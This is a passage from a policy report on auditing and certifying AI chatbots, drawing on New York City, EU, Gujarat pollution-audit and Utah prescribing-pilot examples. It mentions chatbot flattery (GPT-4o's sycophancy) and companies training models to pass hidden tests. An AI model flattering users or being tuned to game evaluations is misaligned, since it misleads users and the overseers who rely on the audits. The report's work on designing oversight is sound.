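The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Its new head, Samuel Levine, is one of the three former officials who wrote Georgetown Law's list of questions for AI companies. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and has proposed rules on AI chatbots. Enforcement could therefore improve. The law's first years are better evidence about unenforced audits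 than about audits in general.

### Audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's platform audits have stronger legal backing than New York City's audits, but vaguer criteria. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) reports that methods for assessing systemic risks are still missing. Without them, auditors can confirm that a company's risk assessment exists much more easily than they can confirm that it is right.

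An audit's result can therefore depend on who defines the vague terms. Suppose a platform decides that a feature harms public debate only if it spreads illegal content. An auditor who accepts this definition could approve the platform's assessment without checking whether the feature makes users more hostile to one another. An auditor who used a feeling thermometer to measure that hostility might conclude that the same feature is harmful.

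A platform must be re-evaluated after it corrects any deficiencies, according to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025). This is an advantage over New York City's audit law, which attaches no consequences to a bad impact ratio. But if an auditor objected that a platform had no written plan for testing new features on teenagers, the platform could write one and pass the next audit without changing the features.

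It is unclear whether the audits have reduced any systemic risk. The Commission's fine against X shows that European law can have consequences, but the fine followed the Commission's own investigation, so it is better evidence for the value of a regulator that can investigate and fine than for that of an auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat introduced India's first system of independent pollution audits. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

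Formally, the auditors were well qualified and fairly independent. Teams had to include people with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. California's new rules for AI auditors rely on broadly similar protections, such as a register from which the state can remove people.

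But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* that plants reporting a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $510 at the time). A thorough audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably never took all the measurements they reported.

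The researchers worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly placed 233 plants in the new system and left the others in the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from other institutions then re-measured emissions after a random 20% of visits, typically within about a week. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

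The re-checks showed that audits under the old system were unreliable. In those audits, 73% of readings for particulates (soot and dust) were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. When engineers re-measured, only 19% of readings were in that range, and most of the rest were higher. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants were breaking the limit for particulates, but audits under the old system cited only 7% for it.

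Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to submit a false reading, according to J-PAL, a research centre whose affiliates ran the experiment. They still reported 39% of readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks, but this gap was less than half as wide as before.

The plants also polluted less, by 28% on average according to J-PAL, mostly because the worst polluters improved. Average particulate levels fell from over 250 parts per million to under 200, still above the legal limit of 150. About 30% of plants in the new system failed to submit an audit each year, often without being punished.

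Duflo and colleagues estimate that honest audits and re-checks cost about $580 more per plant each year. They value the reduction in pollution at about $7,275 per plant, but they describe both estimates as tentative. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. For example, randomly assigning auditors to plants might have achieved little without the re-checks, because an auditor could still have saved money by inventing readings.

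A second experiment suggests that inspecting plants more often is not enough. The researchers arranged for government inspectors to visit a random half of a larger group of plants more often, which raised the average from 1.4 to 3.1 visits a year. The regulator cited these plants for more than twice as many violations, but it did not impose significantly more costly penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity. Pollution did not fall significantly, although the preliminary results are consistent with a modest reduction.

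### How much would carry over to chatbots?

Gujarat's method of choosing and paying auditors would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge every large chatbot company a fee, pool the money, and draw auditors at random from a register such as the one California is setting up. Under Adam's Law, companies will instead hire their own auditors. A fixed fee removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again two years later still has a reason to please the company.

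Randomly assigning auditors requires enough competent ones to choose from. In Gujarat, more auditors applied than the researchers could use, probably because the pay was good. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditors in New York City, and companies have already complained that few firms are qualified to carry out the EU's audits. A regulator might also need separate draws for different skills, since an expert on false news claims may know little about psychosis.

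Re-checks are much harder to copy for AI products because there is no agreed way to measure most of these harms. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but the doctors who rated simulated conversations about mental health often disagreed with one another. A bonus for accuracy could therefore just reward auditors for happening to agree with the checker.

Honest auditors would also get different results by chance. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 5% of test conversations, and two auditors each run 300 new conversations. Even if both grade perfectly, their results will differ by at least three percentage points about one time in ten. A regulator who treated every gap of that size as a sign of cheating would punish many honest auditors.

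The regulator could avoid much of this problem by splitting the re-check in two. One team would regrade a random sample of the auditor's transcripts, without seeing the original grades, to check for lenient grading. Another would rerun some of the tests on the same version of the product, to check that the auditor had not invented or selected the transcripts. The company would have to keep that version available, because an ordinary update could otherwise explain any difference.

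Some requirements are almost as easy to re-check as a chimney's emissions. Two auditors should agree on whether notifications to children are off, whether a session ends after an hour, and whether a chatbot offers a helpline when a user states a plan for suicide. They will agree less often on whether praise is excessive, and less still on whether a political answer is fair. A scheme modelled on Gujarat's could therefore start with the requirements that are easy to re-check.

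Even a perfect re-check would cover only part of what worries people. Gujarat's auditors measured chimney emissions but not illness among people nearby. The state could set a limit on particulates because separate evidence showed that they damage health. Evidence linking chatbots' replies to harm is still limited.

Whether an audit changes what a company does also depends on how much it would cost to improve. Duflo and colleagues heard that many plants already had pollution-control equipment but left it unused, so some may have been able to cut emissions cheaply. Changing a chatbot can be cheap too. OpenAI quickly reduced GPT-4o's flattery by rewriting its hidden instructions. But in the Stanford experiments, people were more likely to want to return to a flattering chatbot, so a company might lose business by reducing flattery, and the penalty for a bad audit would have to outweigh that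 loss.

The table compares the reformed Gujarat system with the other compulsory audits.

| Condition | Gujarat after the reform | New York City | Adam's Law | EU platform audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random draw | Employer | Company | Company |
| Who pays | Central pool | Employer | Company | Company |
| Routine re-checks of auditors' measurements | Yes, after a fifth of visits | No | No | No |
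| Numerical limit | Yes | No | No minimum score | No limit for systemic risks |
| What can follow a bad result | Fines, closure, loss of electricity or water | Nothing under the audit law itself | Civil penalties or a court order if the company broke the law | Corrective measures, and fines if the company broke the law |

Lawmakers could change the first three rows without knowing anything more about chatbots. Setting a numerical limit is harder because someone has to decide how many bad replies are too many. The penalties in California and the EU could be large, but the inspections in Gujarat suggest that companies respond to the penalties they expect a regulator to impose rather than the ones it could impose.

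## What could a certificate require?

A certificate could reasonably require a company to limit how often its chatbot gives a few kinds of clearly dangerous reply, release risky features in stages, and report what happens to users. It could not yet guarantee that a chatbot leaves people's mental health or politics unharmed, because the evidence for this doesn't exist.

### Four kinds of certificate

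A certifying body could check a company's procedures, set a pass mark for the product's behaviour, publish a grade, or decide whether the company may release the product. The table shows how each approach would apply to the café chatbot's memory feature.

| Model | What the certifying body decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Whether the company tested memory and put someone in charge of its risks | Auditors know how to check this | Memory may still be harmful |
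| Behavioural pass mark | Whether the chatbot approves of reckless plans too often | Auditors can repeat the test after each update | The company can train the chatbot for the test |
| Graded rating | How many stars the chatbot earns for each harm | Companies have a reason to do better than the minimum | Users may ignore or misread the stars |
| Approval before release | Whether the company may launch memory | Can stop harm before it reaches anyone | Slow, and some harm takes months to appear |

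Approval before release is the strictest option. The United States made it compulsory for medicines only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, as Brundage and colleagues recount. But an approved pill stays the same, whereas a chatbot may change dozens of times in six months. If every change needed approval, OpenAI could not have reduced GPT-4o's flattery overnight. It would make more sense to require approval only for a short list of risky features, such as long-term memory, and to let companies make urgent safety fixes first and report them afterwards.

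Approval also depends on who checks the product. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against regulators leaving too much of the certification to the manufacturer.

### How thoroughly did the auditor check?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how deeply an auditor investigated and what the audit could have missed. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

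| Level | Length | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Faults that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
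| 3 | Several years | Most concealment | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026.

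Level 2 would suit the memory feature. A level 1 auditor would largely take the company's word that it had tested memory on people in distress. A level 2 auditor would repeat some of those tests, ask staff how they decided to go ahead, and confirm that the public gets the version the company tested.

Much of what levels 3 and 4 add was designed for other risks. For example, auditors would track a company's computing power to find secret training runs, and level 4 is meant to be strong enough to verify a treaty between rival countries. These measures would not help an auditor find out whether an AI product's memory feature makes people lonelier.

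A higher level mainly gives readers more confidence that the company is telling the truth. It doesn't show that the company's tests measure harm. For example, a company could honestly report the results of a loneliness survey that its loneliest users never answered. A certificate for psychological harms should therefore include a separate grade for the evidence about users, with simulated conversations at the bottom and large randomised trials at the top.

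The proposal covers emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm, and it treats large-scale disinformation as a kind of misuse. It leaves out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, though Brundage and colleagues don't object to audits of such changes. Slow polarisation would probably be left out too. The proposal also applies only to companies that develop the most capable models, so it would not cover a companion app that runs on another company's model.

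### Rewarding benefit as well as safety

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to reward companies whose products benefit people. They compared ten existing schemes and tools, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act, and found that none required evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. Only the Swiss-developed Digital Trust Label gave buyers a strong signal that they could recognise and use.

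Their own scheme has tiers. To reach the lowest, a company would submit evidence that many responsible companies already collect, such as safety tests and incident records. Each higher tier would require stronger evidence about what happens to users, an idea borrowed from how medicine ranks studies. Another model is LEED, a rating system for green buildings, in which a building can reach one of four levels without doing well on everything.

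Evidence of benefit is worth asking for, but partial credit works badly for these harms. Good insulation can fairly make up for a building's ordinary plumbing, but a chatbot that encourages one student to die can't offset that by helping a million with homework. Papakonstantinou and colleagues do set a minimum standard for risk below their tiers, but a chatbot scheme would need a separate minimum for each harm, which no amount of benefit could offset.

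They expect certificates to spread partly through purchasing, as happened with SOC 2, a security audit that business customers began to demand from their suppliers. Schools and health services could also demand certified chatbots. But most people choose a chatbot for themselves, and participants in the Stanford experiments preferred flattering ones. A certificate for low sycophancy might therefore win few customers unless a law, an insurer or an app store required it.

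Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that certificates may change little if buyers don't care about them, and see certification as a supplement to law. They point to Connecticut, whose governor signed a law in June 2026 creating a pilot programme for independent organisations that verify AI systems.

### Utah's staged oversight

In October 2026, Utah began letting an app from a company called Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how supervision loosens in three stages:

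- For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
- For up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
- After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the app has passed to a person.

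To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes other rules that a chatbot scheme could copy. Companies must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and doctors then resume reviewing everything. The state publishes each agreement and can end a pilot at any time. Outside auditing firms and academic health organisations examine decision logs and test the safeguards.

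Utah has also tightened its rules for an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. It now needs 250 in each group of medicines, so good results with one group no longer count towards another. In a similar pilot by Legion Health, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and, as supervision loosens, more than 99% on the next 1,000.

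These samples are small. An app that truly agreed with doctors 92% of the time would have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% on its first 100 patients. If none of 500 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 0.6%. That much uncertainty may be tolerable for acne creams, but it would be far too much for a feature that reaches millions of people.

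Doctors and researchers disagree about the Doctronic pilot. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, found meaningful safeguards in it. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the pilot a "flawed regulatory playbook". The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in a letter to the state's AI office on 20 April, and Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending it.

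Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the state had no interest in any company's financial success. However, the AI office's official aims include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public, so it may be reluctant to stop a pilot it helped to set up. A body that certifies chatbots should aim only to protect the public.

Utah's method would need several changes for chatbots. A doctor can check a prescription before the patient gets it, but nobody can approve each reply in millions of live conversations. Nolla can turn away children and people with severe acne, while a chatbot often can't tell that a user is ill. A target of 95% agreement would also be unrealistic for mental health, where clinicians agree with one another much less often than that. A fairer test would be whether clinicians agree with the chatbot about as often as they agree with one another. The State of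 Utah reports that Doctronic met this standard in early data.

### An illustration: memory for 50 million users

Suppose the café chatbot has 50 million users and its maker wants a certificate for long-term memory. This example and its limits are invented to show what a certificate would have to specify.

The company would like to advertise that "memory is safe", but nobody can test a claim that broad. The auditor and the company could agree on three narrower claims about adults who use version 4.2 in English:

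- In simulated conversations about suicide with memory on, the chatbot gives a dangerous reply less than once in 1,000 conversations.
- It approves of harmful plans at most 2 percentage points more often with memory on than with memory off.
- After six months, users with memory are lonelier than users without it by less than 0.05 standard deviations, on average.

Someone has to choose these limits and defend them publicly. If loneliness scores followed a normal distribution, even a shift as small as the loneliness limit across all 50 million users would push about 140,000 more people past a threshold two standard deviations above the mean. A stricter limit would require a much larger trial.

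### Hidden tests

The auditor would write new test conversations and keep them secret from the company. Simulated users would have six months of prepared memories, including some that should make the chatbot more careful, such as a past suicide attempt. Models from several companies would play the users, and clinicians would check a sample of the grades.

For the claim about suicide, the auditor could run 3,000 varied conversations and allow no failures. But a chatbot that gave a dangerous reply once in 5,000 conversations, a fifth of the limit, would fail that test 45% of the time. A larger test would better protect both good products and users. If the auditor ran 10,000 conversations and allowed up to four failures, the same chatbot would fail only about 5% of the time, and a chatbot exactly at the limit would pass about 3% of the time.

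Training to the test is a serious risk because a company can improve its score without making the product safer. The auditor could check for this by comparing the chatbot's results on scenarios the company has seen with its results on new ones of similar difficulty. If the chatbot approved of 3% of harmful plans in the familiar scenarios and 9% in the new ones, the auditor should use 9% as the result for the certificate.

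Brundage and colleagues also want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test conversations. To help enforce this, auditors could plant distinctive strings of text in the tests. If a later model can reproduce one, the company probably trained on it.

### A staged release with stopping rules

If the chatbot passed the hidden tests, the company would release memory in stages, assigning users at random.

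| Stage | Users with memory | Comparison users without it | Minimum length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4 weeks | Clinicians find no dangerous reply that memory made more likely |
| 2 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 6 months | Loneliness stays within the limit, and no named group is clearly worse off |
| 3 | All other adults | 1 million | 12 months | No delayed harm appears |

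In stage 1, clinicians would read conversations from users who had consented. In stage 2, the company would survey people at the start and after six months about loneliness, time spent with other people and dependence on the chatbot. If only 2% answered both surveys, each group would still have 10,000 people, more than the roughly 6,300 needed for the claim about loneliness. The company could not count longer conversations as a benefit, since they might indicate dependence.

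Utah's requirement of no serious adverse events would not work at this scale. If 14 in every 100,000 users die by suicide in an ordinary year, about 35 people in each stage 2 group would die by suicide within six months even if memory had no effect. The groups would have to differ by about 17 deaths before chance became an unlikely explanation, and waiting for that would be indefensible. The release should therefore stop if earlier signs of harm appear, such as clinicians finding clearly more dangerous replies in the group with memory.

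An independent panel should apply these rules, because the product team will want to continue. If the panel compared the groups ten times during the trial and used the usual 5% threshold each time, it would have about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. That risk is acceptable if an alarm only pauses the release while clinicians investigate. Withdrawing the feature permanently should require stronger evidence.

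### Groups that an average would hide

Before the release, the auditor would name the groups most at risk, such as people who live alone, people with a history of psychosis and the heaviest 1% of users. Suppose the chatbot approves of harmful plans in 4% of test conversations with memory off. With memory on, the rate stays at 4% for most simulated users but rises to 24% for those modelled on the heaviest 1%. The average for all users would rise only to 4.2%, well within the limit, even though memory had made the chatbot six times as likely to approve of harmful plans from the 500,000 heaviest users.

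The heaviest 1% of users would include only about 5,000 people in each stage 2 group, so the company would have to pay more of them to answer the surveys. The auditor would also need to allow for chance failures. If a standard used five measures in each of four groups, a harmless product would have about a 64% chance of failing at least one of the 20 comparisons, assuming independent comparisons and the 5% threshold. A single bad result should therefore pause the release and trigger a quick repeat test in that group.

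### The public summary

A useful public summary could be very short:

> This certificate covers version 4.2 for adults using it in English. It does not cover under-18s. Crisis replies and loneliness after six months were within their limits. Approval of harmful plans was 1.1 points higher with memory on, which is within the limit. Polarisation was not tested. The certificate is based on a Level 2 audit and is valid for one year unless suspended.

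Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company could publish the summary and the auditor could confirm that it is fair. The full version should also report margins of error, results for each group, and any access the company refused.

A certificate can still reassure people too much. The public believes that a financial audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less, a long-standing problem that Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap". Utah states that its pilots are not endorsements, yet Nolla announced its pilot as the first of its kind authorised by a state regulator. A parent who saw a seal on the café chatbot might stop asking what their child tells it, even though the certificate covered only use by adults.

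The certifying body could ban companies from advertising the certificate without stating its exclusions. It should also show the label to a sample of users and ask what it means. If many answered "safe", the body should change the label before using it.

### New audits and suspension

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which a certificate depends on stated conditions, such as the model's version and safety settings, and the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate when one of those conditions changes. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on which changes are large enough to require this.

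For the café chatbot, some triggers are fairly obvious: a new model, longer memory, weaker crisis safeguards, or notifications that draw on what the chatbot remembers. Smaller updates would get a quick automated test. The auditor should compare each update with the certified version rather than with the version just before it. Otherwise, ten updates that each raised approval of harmful plans by half a point could all pass, even though together they raised it by five points.

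A change of ownership should also trigger a review. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* reports that 38 attorneys general asked in October 2026 for child-safety and privacy protections in any sale of Character.AI's business during its bankruptcy. A buyer could acquire years of users' private conversations along with a chatbot, then dismiss the staff whose work earned the certificate.

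Standards can become outdated even if the product stays the same. Brundage and colleagues recommend setting lasting goals and updating the methods. For example, the rule that memory must not make the chatbot more likely to encourage someone in danger could stand for years, while the auditor replaced the test conversations every few months.

The certifying body would suspend the certificate if the chatbot exceeded a limit, or if the company hid a serious incident, made an undeclared change or refused the auditor access without good reason. It would publish the suspension within a day, and the company could appeal while the suspension stayed in force. The company would have to stop offering memory to new users. Some existing users may be distressed if the chatbot suddenly lost its memory of them, so unless the danger was immediate, the company could stop the chatbot from storing anything new,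 explain why, and switch memory off gradually.

### Small firms and scarce auditors

A $1 million audit would cost the café chatbot's maker 2 cents per user, but it would cost the maker of an app with 20,000 users $50 per user and might put that company out of business. Small companion apps can be among the riskiest products, though, so exempting them completely would be a mistake.

Sharing the work would be cheaper. The company that makes a model could pay to have it audited, and the small firms that build on it would need checks only on what they add, such as instructions and memory. A public body could provide the crisis tests for free. Small firms could not run a trial with a million users, so they would have to rely on larger companies' trials of similar features, and the small firms' certificates should make this clear.

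Auditors are scarce too, and few people understand both AI and psychosis. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for parts of it. They also propose training academics, including graduate students, to help with audits. Even so, a certifying body would probably have to begin with the largest products and the riskiest features, because certifying everything at once would lead to many hurried audits.

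### What each harm can support now

For **mental-health harm**, a certificate could set a pass mark for a few crisis situations. Nearly all clinicians would agree that a chatbot should offer help to someone who describes a plan for suicide, and should not explain how to carry it out. For dependence and delusion, a certificate could reasonably require companies to report test results, incidents and trial outcomes. It should not set a pass mark for these, because clinicians often disagree about individual replies and nobody knows how much a bad reply raises the risk of illness. Long-term effects still need funded research.

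A certificate should also require companies to publish **sycophancy** results separately for each kind of test, along with a measure of needless criticism. It could forbid updates that make these results clearly worse, as in the memory example. A fixed pass mark for all products would still be premature.

For **misinformation**, a certificate could reasonably set a pass mark for questions that have an official answer, such as how to register to vote or who qualifies for a benefit. The pass mark should limit both wrong answers and refusals. For contested news and political claims, companies should report their error rates, along with the questions asked and the number of answers behind each rate, and let readers judge. In the United States, a voluntary certificate would raise fewer free-speech problems than a legal limit on false answers.

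Funding research is the only defensible option for **polarisation**. Researchers have not yet shown which everyday chatbot replies make people dislike their political opponents, so an auditor would not know which replies to count. A pass mark could also push companies to make their chatbots avoid politics altogether, even though some chatbots have made people less hostile. Large companies could help by adding a feeling thermometer, which asks people how warmly they feel towards a group, to the surveys they run during staged releases and sharing the results with independent researchers.
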